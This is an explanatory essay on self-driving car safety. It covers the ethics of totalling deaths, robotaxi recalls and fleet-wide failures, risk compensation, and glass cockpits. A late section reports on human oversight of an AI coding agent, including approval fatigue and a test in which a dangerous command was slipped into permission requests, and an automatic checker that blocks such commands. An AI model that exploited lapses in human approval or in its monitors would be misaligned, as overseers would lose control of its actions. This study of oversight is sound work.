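A pedestrian who dies gets nothing from the survival of a passenger, because they are different people. Adding up deaths nonetheless treats the passenger's survival as making up for the pedestrian's death. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, argues against cost-benefit totals from this separateness of persons and from the priority of avoiding harm over providing benefits. Pedestrians have a further complaint because, unlike the passengers, they did not choose to ride in the car.

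A German government ethics commission took a similar view in 2017. Koopman and Widen report that it rejected offsetting one life against another in an unavoidable crash, and said that cars should not shift harm onto people who don't directly benefit from automation. But it accepted that reducing the number of innocent people hurt might sometimes be justified.

The obvious reply is that the people the cars save are separate persons too. If the city bans the cars, 35 other people a year die who would have lived. Nobody can name them, because nobody can tell which passengers would have had a fatal crash, but their deaths are just as bad. RAND's argument about the harm of delay is based on these deaths. The 15 pedestrians whom human drivers kill each year did not consent to the risk either.

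People who prioritize avoiding harm could answer that approving the cars helps to kill pedestrians, while refusing them only fails to save passengers. That distinction matters for a private person deciding whether to push someone into danger. It is less convincing for a government that also licenses human drivers and builds the roads, because whichever cars it allows, it permits a system it knows will kill people.

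A better reason to worry about adding up deaths is that some people get the risk without the benefit. Suppose a million people live in the city and all walk equally, 800,000 of them also travel by car, and all the non-pedestrian deaths in the table happened in cars. The yearly risk of death for a car user falls from about 121 in a million to 93, so car users could reasonably accept the change even though it makes walking more dangerous for them. For the 200,000 people who only walk, the risk rises from 15 in a million to 30.

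Supporters of totals can point out that these people would still be much safer than car users, but their extra risk comes from cars that other people ride in, and those who can't afford a ride have little choice. Koopman imagines a version of this for the whole United States, in which robotaxi riders never die but pedestrian deaths triple. Tripling the 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022 would give about 22,600. That is still far below the present total of around 40,000 road deaths, but the change would make richer people in cars safer while putting poorer people on foot in more danger.

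### Do machines face an unfair standard?

Koopman also imagines that automated cars replace every human driver and cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings near schools, hit by speeding cars that ran a red light. According to Koopman, defenders of the industry complain that people would unfairly blame robotaxis for all 10,000 deaths and ignore the 30,000 lives saved.

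Their complaint is partly justified. No one has to drive better than average to get a licence, and governments license 18-year-olds despite knowing that they crash more often. The law also lets people buy heavier vehicles that protect their occupants but put others at greater risk. If regulators banned automated cars for any rise in pedestrian deaths, they would be applying a standard that they have never applied to human driving.

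But the complaint doesn't work against the negligence rule. A person who runs a red light and kills a child can face prosecution, no matter how many lives other drivers have saved. Koopman and Widen want computers held to the same standard. There are also good reasons to be stricter with a fleet than with an 18-year-old, because young drivers are a small share of traffic and usually improve with age, while a fleet may repeat the same fault in every car until engineers correct it.

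The best defence of judging safety by total harm is that it still gives engineers a reason to fix a fault when they can. In Koopman's scenario, stopping the cars from running red lights near schools would save up to 10,000 more lives a year, so anyone who wants the lowest total should insist on the repair. The disagreement is about what to do until the fault is fixed. If the repair took six months and people drove themselves during that time, about 20,000 people would die, compared with 5,000 if the faulty cars kept running. Keeping the cars away from schools would mostly avoid that choice, provided human drivers were safer there.

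Koopman answers that a single number lets good results in one area offset bad conduct in another, and prefers a set of minimum limits. Koopman compares these to a person's need for both air and water, since extra air is no use to someone without water. Fixed limits do make it harder for a company to put off a repair by pointing to its good average. But the comparison goes too far, because 35 fewer deaths among other road users are a real gain even if more pedestrians die.

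Much of Koopman and Widen's case is also a prediction about what the public will accept. They cite a survey by Liu, Yang and Xu which found that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. By Waymo's own figures, its injury crash rate is five to six times lower than human drivers'. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026) also says that getting risk below a set threshold does not guarantee that society will accept it. Public anger could lead to deaths by causing the kind of backlash that RAND's Kalra warned about, even though it doesn't show that a car is morally unacceptable.

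### Where the two sides agree

In practice the two sides are closer than their examples suggest. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo decides whether a new version of its system is ready. Citing Koopman and Widen, it says that choosing between overall results and conduct in single events is a "false choice". Waymo's twelve criteria include how predicted crash rates compare with those of people, whether the system obeys traffic rules, and how it behaves near pedestrians and cyclists. Koopman doesn't demand perfection, and sees no reason to hold back a car once it meets every limit.

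Waymo can also approve a version for fewer miles, certain places or milder weather. A company could first deploy the car in the example in areas where few people walk, while its engineers work to reduce the danger to pedestrians. Passengers would still get some of the benefit, and far fewer pedestrians would be exposed to the danger.

They still differ over what should happen when a car fails on one point. In Koopman's view, a car that breaks any single limit is unacceptable, however well it does on the others. Waymo's safety board considers all twelve criteria together and gives none formal priority, although single events have blocked or restricted releases in the past. Under Koopman's rule, the doubling of pedestrian deaths would be enough to stop the cars in the example. Waymo's board might well stop them too, but Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell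 how large an increase in risk to pedestrians the board would accept.

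## New failures in driverless fleets, and how much they count

Crash studies give a fairly good idea of how many injuries Waymo's cars avoid, but much less information about the failures driverless cars add, because most of these did not end in a crash. Since 2023, driverless cars have passed stopped school buses, driven into floodwater and closed freeway lanes, and stalled in front of ambulances. Human drivers do most of these things too, but thousands of driverless cars can share a weakness, and one event can expose it in many of them on the same day.

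In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect must file a recall with NHTSA, even if it can fix every car with a software update. These filings are among the best public records of what went wrong.

### Situations that the software misjudges

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped correctly but set off again too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cause was a feature that keeps the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused this problem until a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour. The software could then wrongly calculate that a waiting car was in the bus's way, and move it on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In one Austin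 case, a car drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a different kind of failure. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected possibly impassable water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio and that crews recovered it four days later. Better sensors would not have helped, because the car had already detected the water.

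In June 2026, an empty car operated by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, drove through heavy smoke into an active fire scene that had no cones around it, then braked hard while trying to steer away. A remote worker guided it back out. Zoox found no injuries and no similar events, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

Closed freeway lanes have been Waymo's most persistent problem. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

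The same month, a police officer directing traffic gave a Waymo a hand signal to stop, and it did. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. The car set off and collided with another vehicle because its software did not reliably keep obeying a stop signal once the officer was out of view, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

These failures all look like limits of ability rather than broken parts, and two of them came from conflicts between rules that make sense separately. A car should get out of a bus's way but also wait while children cross, and it should avoid hazards on the freeway but also keep out of closed lanes. Adding such rules lets a car handle more situations, but it also creates more pairs that can conflict, from 45 pairs with ten rules to 190 with twenty.

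### Stopping as a hazard

A driverless car that can't work out what to do generally slows down or stops. This is sensible on a quiet street, but sudden braking can hurt the people inside or cause the driver behind to crash, and a stopped car can block a road that someone urgently needs.

Test drivers, who sit at the wheel of cars under development, have suffered many of the known braking injuries. OSHA records that TechCrunch obtained show at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (2026). Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, and one driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. The cars often braked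 for debris that wasn't there, as Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026) explains.

These injuries can't be turned into a rate without the number of hours driven. Passengers probably experience less of this braking, since test cars may run unfinished software. The IIHS study also suggests that the braking doesn't make other drivers rear-end Waymo's cars unusually often. Still, some test drivers are hurt while helping to make the cars safer for everyone else.

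Another new failure affects emergency crews. In July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. The agency had documented cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances, or failing to respond to flares and cones, and it told developers that such scenes are not rare edge cases.

A stalled driverless car takes firefighters away from the emergency while they try to move it. They first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker, and finally may have to move the car themselves, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

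### Moving after a crash

A driverless car that pulls over after a crash can do more harm than one that stays put. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but also hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and began its usual manoeuvre of pulling over out of traffic. The woman was still under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph and seriously injured her.

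Human drivers might also have hit the pedestrian, but most would have known she was under the car. Cruise recalled 950 cars to make them stay still after such a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar event with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had then driven only about 5 million miles without a driver, so the company could easily have seen no such event. Waymo's fleet now drives 200 million miles a year, and a fault of that frequency would cause 2 to 20 events over that distance.

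California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, saying the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging. Outsiders learn about unusual failures largely from the companies responsible for them, so a misleading report can hide a hazard that wouldn't show up in crash totals.

Zoox found a related weakness in 2025. One of its cars could start moving from a stop without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025).

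Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. If engineers make a car quicker to clear the road, it blocks fewer ambulances but is more likely to move when someone is underneath it or a child is crossing. Greater capability can help, because a car that can tell these situations apart reduces both dangers.

### One fault in many cars

A common-cause failure is one fault that makes many machines fail together or in the same way. Suppose a company runs 3,000 cars, and each has a 1 in 3,000 chance of stalling on a given day. If the cars fail independently, one stalls per day on average, and ten or more stall on the same day only about once in 25,000 years.

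Now suppose the cars never stall separately, but a shared fault stops them all on one day in 3,000, or about once in eight years. The average is still one stalled car a day, but on the worst day 3,000 cars stall.

The harm is greater in the second case because the stalled cars all need help at once. Say the company has ten recovery crews, and each takes half an hour to clear a car. When cars fail independently, each normally blocks the road for half an hour, which adds up to about 1,500 hours of obstruction over 3,000 days. After the shared fault, the last cars block the road for 150 hours, and the total obstruction is about 226,000 hours, or 150 times as much. The shared fault is also easy to miss beforehand, because someone who watched the fleet for a year would have an 89% chance of seeing no failure.

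San Francisco had a milder version on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that requests surged and replies fell behind. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, but in the larger fleet, waiting for them made cars stop in the road.

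Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure", because the company couldn't help so many cars at once, and said Waymo should have suspended service sooner. Smith, the legal scholar who traced the 94% statistic, noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that stalled robotaxis were also blocking one another. Clearing them may therefore require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car separately.

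SFMTA reports that the 829 Waymo cars operating in the affected area had 1,593 stalls of more than two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to be the number of stalls, not the number of cars. Most of the cars eventually drove on. Staff had to retrieve cars by hand up to 64 times.

One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed firefighters at two fires. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Waymo says it had suspended service by then, but stopping new rides didn't remove the cars that were already stuck. SFMTA warns that its records undercount such incidents because staff were busy with the emergency, and that it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power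 cut.

On 31 March 2026, a fault inside Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped at least 100 cars on the road in Wuhan, in what police called a "system failure" (The Express Tribune, 2026). Some passengers were stuck for hours, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). Police reported no injuries, though videos showed other vehicles running into some of the stopped cars. China then suspended new robotaxi licences, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

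Cars can also fail together without any central breakdown, because they run the same software and meet the same problem. The seven cars that entered closed lanes on 18 May are one example. *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (The Independent, 2024) describes another, in which two Waymo cars hit the same truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. When a human driver misjudges an odd-looking truck, there is no reason to expect the next driver to do the same.

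### Correcting a whole fleet

Shared software also lets a company correct every car at once. Waymo finished its first software fix for the school-bus problem on 17 November 2025, eight weeks after the first event it knew of. Zoox updated its cars 25 days after one drove into the smoke. No course or campaign could change every human driver's habits that quickly, and each year's new drivers have to learn from scratch.

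The repairs have had mixed results:

| Problem | Cars recalled | First repair or restriction | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses (Waymo) | 3,067 | Software update, finished 17 November 2025 | More violations, and a new NHTSA inquiry in November 2026 |
| Flooded roads (Waymo) | 3,791 | Driving restrictions on 20 April 2026, the day of the event | Permanent repair still in development in May 2026 |
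| Freeway construction (Waymo) | 3,871 | Software update, finished 29 June 2026 | 11 more entries into closed lanes, and a second recall |
| Heavy smoke (Zoox) | 105 | Software update on 15 July 2026 | Too little evidence to judge |
| Police hand signals (Waymo) | 4,488 | Software update, finished 6 November 2026 | Too recent to judge |

The school-bus update removed only one cause of the problem. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus's signals were on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. These are preliminary findings from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the NTSB, the federal crash investigator. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo was still waiting.

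*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that by late January Austin's school district had recorded 23 violations and Atlanta's nine. NHTSA later found that most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after the repair. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, which suggests that later changes worked better, although that period includes the summer holidays.

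The freeway repair was also too narrow. Waymo improved how its cars recognised construction zones and resumed freeway trips in late June. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight cars failed to recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or work vehicles. Waymo then restricted where its cars could drive, but three more entered a marked construction zone on 9 November. Waymo had still not finished a permanent repair when it announced the second recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

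Zoox has had repeated trouble with braking. In March 2025 it recalled 258 cars for unexpected hard braking, but SlashGear reports that test drivers still complained of hard braking and injuries in July 2026. Zoox's fourth and last numbered recall of 2025 was for cars that crossed lane lines near intersections, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025).

Updates can also spread new faults. The August 2025 release that caused the school-bus problem reached much of Waymo's fleet in mid-September, and the first known event followed on 22 September. Releasing software gradually limits the damage only if the fault appears before most cars have the update, so companies also need ways to find such faults before release. Even so, a company that acts on the first warning and can restrict its whole fleet within a day has a strong advantage over a road authority trying to correct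 millions of drivers.

### What crash statistics leave out

Crash statistics include some of these harms, such as the collision at the police-controlled junction and crashes in which another driver runs into a stalled robotaxi. The Cruise case counts as one injury crash, as it would have if the car had not dragged the woman afterwards.

But IIHS removed reports in which no real crash occurred, so a car doesn't raise the crash rate if it blocks an ambulance, passes a school bus without hitting a child, or drives through a construction zone without hitting a worker. Driverless crash rates also exclude injuries to test drivers from braking, because test cars have someone at the wheel. Waymo's crash rate per mile can therefore keep falling, as the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found, while such problems continue.

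A crash count can also make a driverless car look worse than it was. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and estimates from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that is right, the impact had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with the human driver. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was being cautious enough for a school zone. Waymo's comparison doesn't settle this, because it starts from the speed the car was already going.

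There is little evidence on how much danger these failures pose when they don't cause a crash. Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, so violations may be rare, but its recall filing gives no rate for human drivers to compare them with. The latest 11 entries by its cars into closed freeway lanes caused no collisions. But with so few cases, the chance of a collision per entry could be as high as about 24%, and the people at risk would often be workers on foot.

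Waymo's figures imply about 55 fewer serious-injury crashes over 271 million miles, or about 26 if only half of those miles replaced human driving. As a rough comparison, if one blocked ambulance in 50 led to a death or serious injury that a clear road would have prevented, Waymo's cars would have had to block about 1,300 ambulances to offset the smaller benefit. At one in ten, the number would be 260. San Francisco identified one seriously delayed ambulance during the power cut, so even with heavy undercounting, the added harm on ordinary city streets is probably much smaller than the harm avoided.

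A disaster could change that. SFMTA is concerned about earthquakes, after which gas leaks start fires and people may need to evacuate, and it wants companies' emergency plans to grow with their fleets. Waymo's fleet has probably prevented about four deaths at most, because few deaths would be expected over its mileage at the national rate. Stalled cars that delayed fire engines or blocked an evacuation route could cause more deaths than that in one night. Nobody has published an estimate of how likely this is, and Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how many remote workers it has per car.

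## Do people use up the safety gained?

The new failures in driverless fleets come from the cars and the companies that run them. But people can also "use up" added safety by taking more risks, as the injury prevention expert James Hedlund put it.

People may offset a safety gain by watching the machine less, taking more risk in the same activity, or attempting harder things. A driver whose car helps with steering and braking might look at a phone, drive faster, or set off on a foggy night instead of staying at home.

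Suppose engineers expect a device to cut a city's road injuries from 100 a year to 60, but injuries fall only to 70. If changes in driving explain the whole shortfall, drivers have used up 10 of the expected reduction of 40, an offset of 25%. At an offset of 100%, the device doesn't reduce injuries at all, and above 100% injuries rise. But the same shortfall would appear if the engineers had overestimated the device's effect.

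### Why people stop watching reliable machines

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of why people are poor at supervising machines, based mainly on industrial plants. The argument begins with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer can't work out how to automate. Mostly they watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

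Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly and in few steps, but after a long period of only watching may overshoot in both directions, as a beginner does. Operators also forget knowledge they rarely use. They need time to learn what the plant is doing, and those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time, and needs more skill than usual because something has probably gone wrong.

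Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can alert them to a problem, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Plant managers sometimes made operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Companies also often install a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than a person, so the person can't check each decision in real time.

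Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators could run the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator, that machines should fail in obvious ways, and that the system should shut itself down where stopping is simple and cheap. Bainbridge did not measure how much safety is lost when people stop watching, but it is possible to work out limits on that loss.

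Suppose an old machine makes 10 dangerous errors per 1,000 hours and its operator catches 90% of them, so one gets through. A new machine makes only one in the same time. If the operator stops watching, that error gets through, so the safety gain is gone but nobody is worse off. But if the operator had caught 99% of the old machine's errors, only 0.1 would have got through, and the new machine without supervision would be ten times as dangerous as the old one with it. Watching less therefore does the most harm where operators used to catch nearly every error.

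### Drivers who share the work with the car

Partial automation steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a month-long study of Volvo's version, Pilot Assist. Drivers were much more likely to do things like check a phone or eat when the system was on than when they drove unassisted. Some did more of this as they grew used to the system, and others did it from the start. The 29 volunteers were distracted for 30% of the time they drove with the system on, according to Malay Mail (2024).

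Many drivers in a similar study of Tesla's Autopilot quickly learned the timing of its reminders to pay attention. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, which mostly kept the warnings from escalating. However, a driver can nudge the wheel without looking at the road.

Distraction matters for safety only if it leads to crashes. IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash and insurance records that partial automation prevents crashes, and compared it to conveniences such as power windows. The clearest results came from BMW and Nissan cars that had been on the road for several years. These findings could mean either that the system prevents some crashes while inattention causes as many others, or that the system never prevented many crashes. We can't tell which from crash totals.

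Design seems to influence how ready drivers are to step in. Some partial automation systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering, while others switch off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used such systems. The survey asked what they would do in situations that most drivers find unnerving. Owners whose systems stay on chose to continue hands-free 40% to 48% less often than owners whose systems switch off. Alexandra Mueller, who led the research, suggested that people hesitate to intervene if they then have to turn the system back on. The effect on actual driving could be smaller, because the survey recorded only what owners said they would do, and cautious people may prefer cars whose systems stay on.

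### How closely people check AI agents

Users of AI agents have a similar job. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the approach.

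Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer protecting real files. Anthropic also used the results to justify a product change. Even so, the decline over a session is what we would expect if Bainbridge's argument is right.

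Anthropic replaced most permission requests with an automatic check called auto mode. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and it did no worse in long sessions. Anthropic made it the default for individual and small-team subscribers in August 2026. Automatic checking is a sensible answer to approval fatigue, but someone still has to notice its mistakes. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

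Long-time users were already giving the agent more freedom. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users no longer approving every step and instead intervening when something goes wrong. That may work well when an agent goes off course slowly, but a command can delete a database in a second, before the user can intervene.

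### Seat belts and reckless driving

Economists have argued about the second form of offset, taking more risk, since the 1970s. The first US car-safety rules, from 1966, required seat belts and other protective equipment. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, reasoned that drivers have less reason to avoid fast or careless driving when a belt makes a crash less harmful to them. If people drive more recklessly as a result, they will have more crashes.

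To test this, Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules and compared it with the actual rate. In an interview about the work, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he recalls finding that the rules had led to more accidents but less harmful ones, leaving the number of driver deaths unchanged. The abstract of *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) is more cautious, calling the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

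People would have to change their behaviour a lot to cancel out a safety gain completely. If a seat belt cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 20%, drivers would need to have 25% more crashes to lose that benefit. Pedestrians would then be worse off, because they would face the extra crashes without a belt to protect them. Even if the extra crashes cancelled only part of the drivers' benefit, they could shift risk to pedestrians.

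Later researchers mostly accepted the theory but disputed the size of the effect. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset but concluded that the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. Peltzman now calls his original study "primitive", and he has never advised anyone against wearing a seat belt.

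Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) reviewed the tests and noted that most had found some offset. But those tests used combined figures, such as national totals, which also change with things like the economy and the number of young drivers. Such figures can't show whether the people who got safer cars were the ones who started driving differently. These findings make some offset likely, but they are a poor guide to its size.

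### Does risk return to a fixed level?

The psychologist Gerald Wilde (2011) makes the stronger claim in *Safety Incentive Programmes* that the offset is complete in the long run. According to this theory, risk homeostasis, people accept a target level of risk in return for benefits such as getting somewhere quickly. If a safer road makes driving feel less risky than the target, they drive faster or less carefully until the risk they feel matches the target again. Only lowering the target, for example by rewarding drivers who avoid accidents, would reduce accidents for good.

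Wilde's theory is about risk per hour on the road or per person per year, not per mile. If people drive 20% faster at the same risk per hour, their risk per mile falls by 17%. A long decline in crashes per mile therefore doesn't refute the theory. Wilde accepts that this decline has happened, but argues that accidents per head of population showed no downward trend over the twentieth century, once periods of high unemployment are taken into account.

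Wilde's examples show that drivers adapt. In New South Wales, cars went 3.2 km/h faster for each extra 30 centimetres of lane width. In Finland, researchers compared 548 kilometres of road with new reflector posts to 586 kilometres without them. Drivers went faster in the dark where there were posts, and the accident rate did not appear to fall. When Sweden and Iceland switched to driving on the right, serious accidents fell sharply at first, then returned to their earlier trend as people discovered the roads were less dangerous than they had feared.

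These examples are weaker evidence that risk returns to a fixed level. Drivers can speed up on a wider road and still be safer than before. To hold their crash risk at a fixed level, they would also have to measure it, and they have no accurate way to do so. At the rate for human drivers in the IIHS study, about four reportable crashes per million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year has one about every 20 years. Drivers must therefore rely mainly on how dangerous the road feels, and a stronger car body can reduce the danger without making the road feel safer.

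### The Munich taxis

The most direct test of Wilde's theory used anti-lock brakes, which keep a car's wheels from locking so that the driver can still steer while braking hard. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes how researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers in Munich to cabs with or without these brakes. Without random assignment, careful drivers might have chosen the better brakes. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

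Wilde reports that the cabs with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents and that their drivers drove less carefully. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes helped in some conditions.

The result is good evidence that drivers changed their behaviour, but it doesn't prove that they used up the whole safety benefit. Before the trial, an analysis of past crashes predicted that anti-lock brakes would prevent only 10% to 15% of severe crashes in Germany. A study would need more than 600 severe crashes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 15% reduction. Taxi drivers may also be unusually willing to trade safety for speed, because a faster trip leaves time for another fare.

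Results from ordinary American cars were mixed. Harless and Hoffer's *The antilock braking system anomaly* summarises research on 1992 General Motors models. Cars with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles, but their own occupants were more likely to die. An update covering 1996 to 1998 found that the added risk to occupants had shrunk considerably. People outside the car benefited, whereas Peltzman's argument about seat belts implies that they would be worse off.

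Racing drivers come closest to using up all the safety they gain. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimated that safety improvements in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. This is plausible because racing drivers can win by using a safer car to drive faster. Commuters gain much less from driving faster, so the same result is unlikely on ordinary roads.

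### Digital cockpits and harder flights

People can also use a better machine to attempt things they would otherwise avoid, as with the mountain guide's harder climbs. Small aircraft are a well-studied example.

In the early 2000s, manufacturers replaced the dials in light aircraft with glass cockpits, which are screens that combine flight instruments, maps and other information. The NTSB's *Introduction of Glass Cockpit Avionics into Light Aircraft* (2010) compared 8,364 aircraft built between 2002 and 2006. Between 2002 and 2008, those with screens had 125 accidents, 39 of them fatal, while those with dials had 141, 23 of them fatal.

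Nearly twice as many aircraft had screens as had dials, so accident rates per hour are more useful than counts. For 2006 and 2007, both groups had between 3.7 and 3.8 accidents per 100,000 flight hours. But the fatal accident rate was more than twice as high with screens (1.03) as with dials (0.43). AeroSafety World's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010) notes that the fatal rates were imprecise because they came from small numbers.

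The circumstances of the accidents suggest that the two groups did different kinds of flying. Aircraft with screens had higher accident rates at night and in weather that requires flying by instruments. The pilots in those accidents were older and had more flying hours and higher qualifications, so a lack of general experience doesn't explain the difference. But they may have had little experience with the screens, since US rules didn't require training on specific equipment.

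The screens also introduced a new kind of failure. In one accident, a blocked air-pressure tube disabled the airspeed, altitude and rate-of-climb readings. With dials, it would have disabled only the airspeed reading.

In *NTSB report on glass cockpits leaves unanswered questions*, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association objected that the NTSB had not accounted for the type of trip. A long business flight through cloud is more dangerous than a training flight around an airfield on a clear day, whatever instruments the pilot has. According to Aviation Safety, the manufacturers' association made a similar objection but said that the screens themselves had encouraged longer flights.

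If so, the longer trips cited in defence of the screens are also what offsets their safety benefit. Comparing similar trips shows whether screens make a given flight safer, but a test of whether pilots who get screens are safer overall must also count the extra danger of the longer trips they then choose to make.

A later, larger AOPA study, Kenny's *The Accident Record of Technologically Advanced Aircraft*, tracked 20,767 aircraft built between 1996 and 2010 and separated them by type. The table shows fatal accidents from 2001 to 2010, with the rate per 1,000 aircraft-years in brackets. It leaves out Diamond aircraft, which had too few accidents to analyse.

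| Aircraft | Dials | Screens |
|---|---|---|
| Cessna 172 and Piper PA-28, often used for training | 31 (0.90) | 4 (0.59) |
| More powerful models of older design | 60 (1.19) | 12 (0.75) |
| Cirrus and Columbia, fast newer designs | 6 (1.93) | 43 (1.80) |
| All of these | 97 (1.10) | 59 (1.27) |

Within each type of aircraft, the fatal accident rate was lower with screens than with dials, but the overall rate was higher with screens because of the mix of aircraft. Cirrus and Columbia aircraft, which had the highest fatal rates with either kind of instrument, made up 51% of the time in service with screens and under 4% with dials. If the fleet with screens had had the same mix of types as the fleet with dials, its fatal rate would have been about 0.72, a third lower than the rate with dials. Two of the groups had only 4 and 12 fatal accidents, so that difference could be due to chance, but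 the study doesn't support the idea that screens made a given type of aircraft deadlier.

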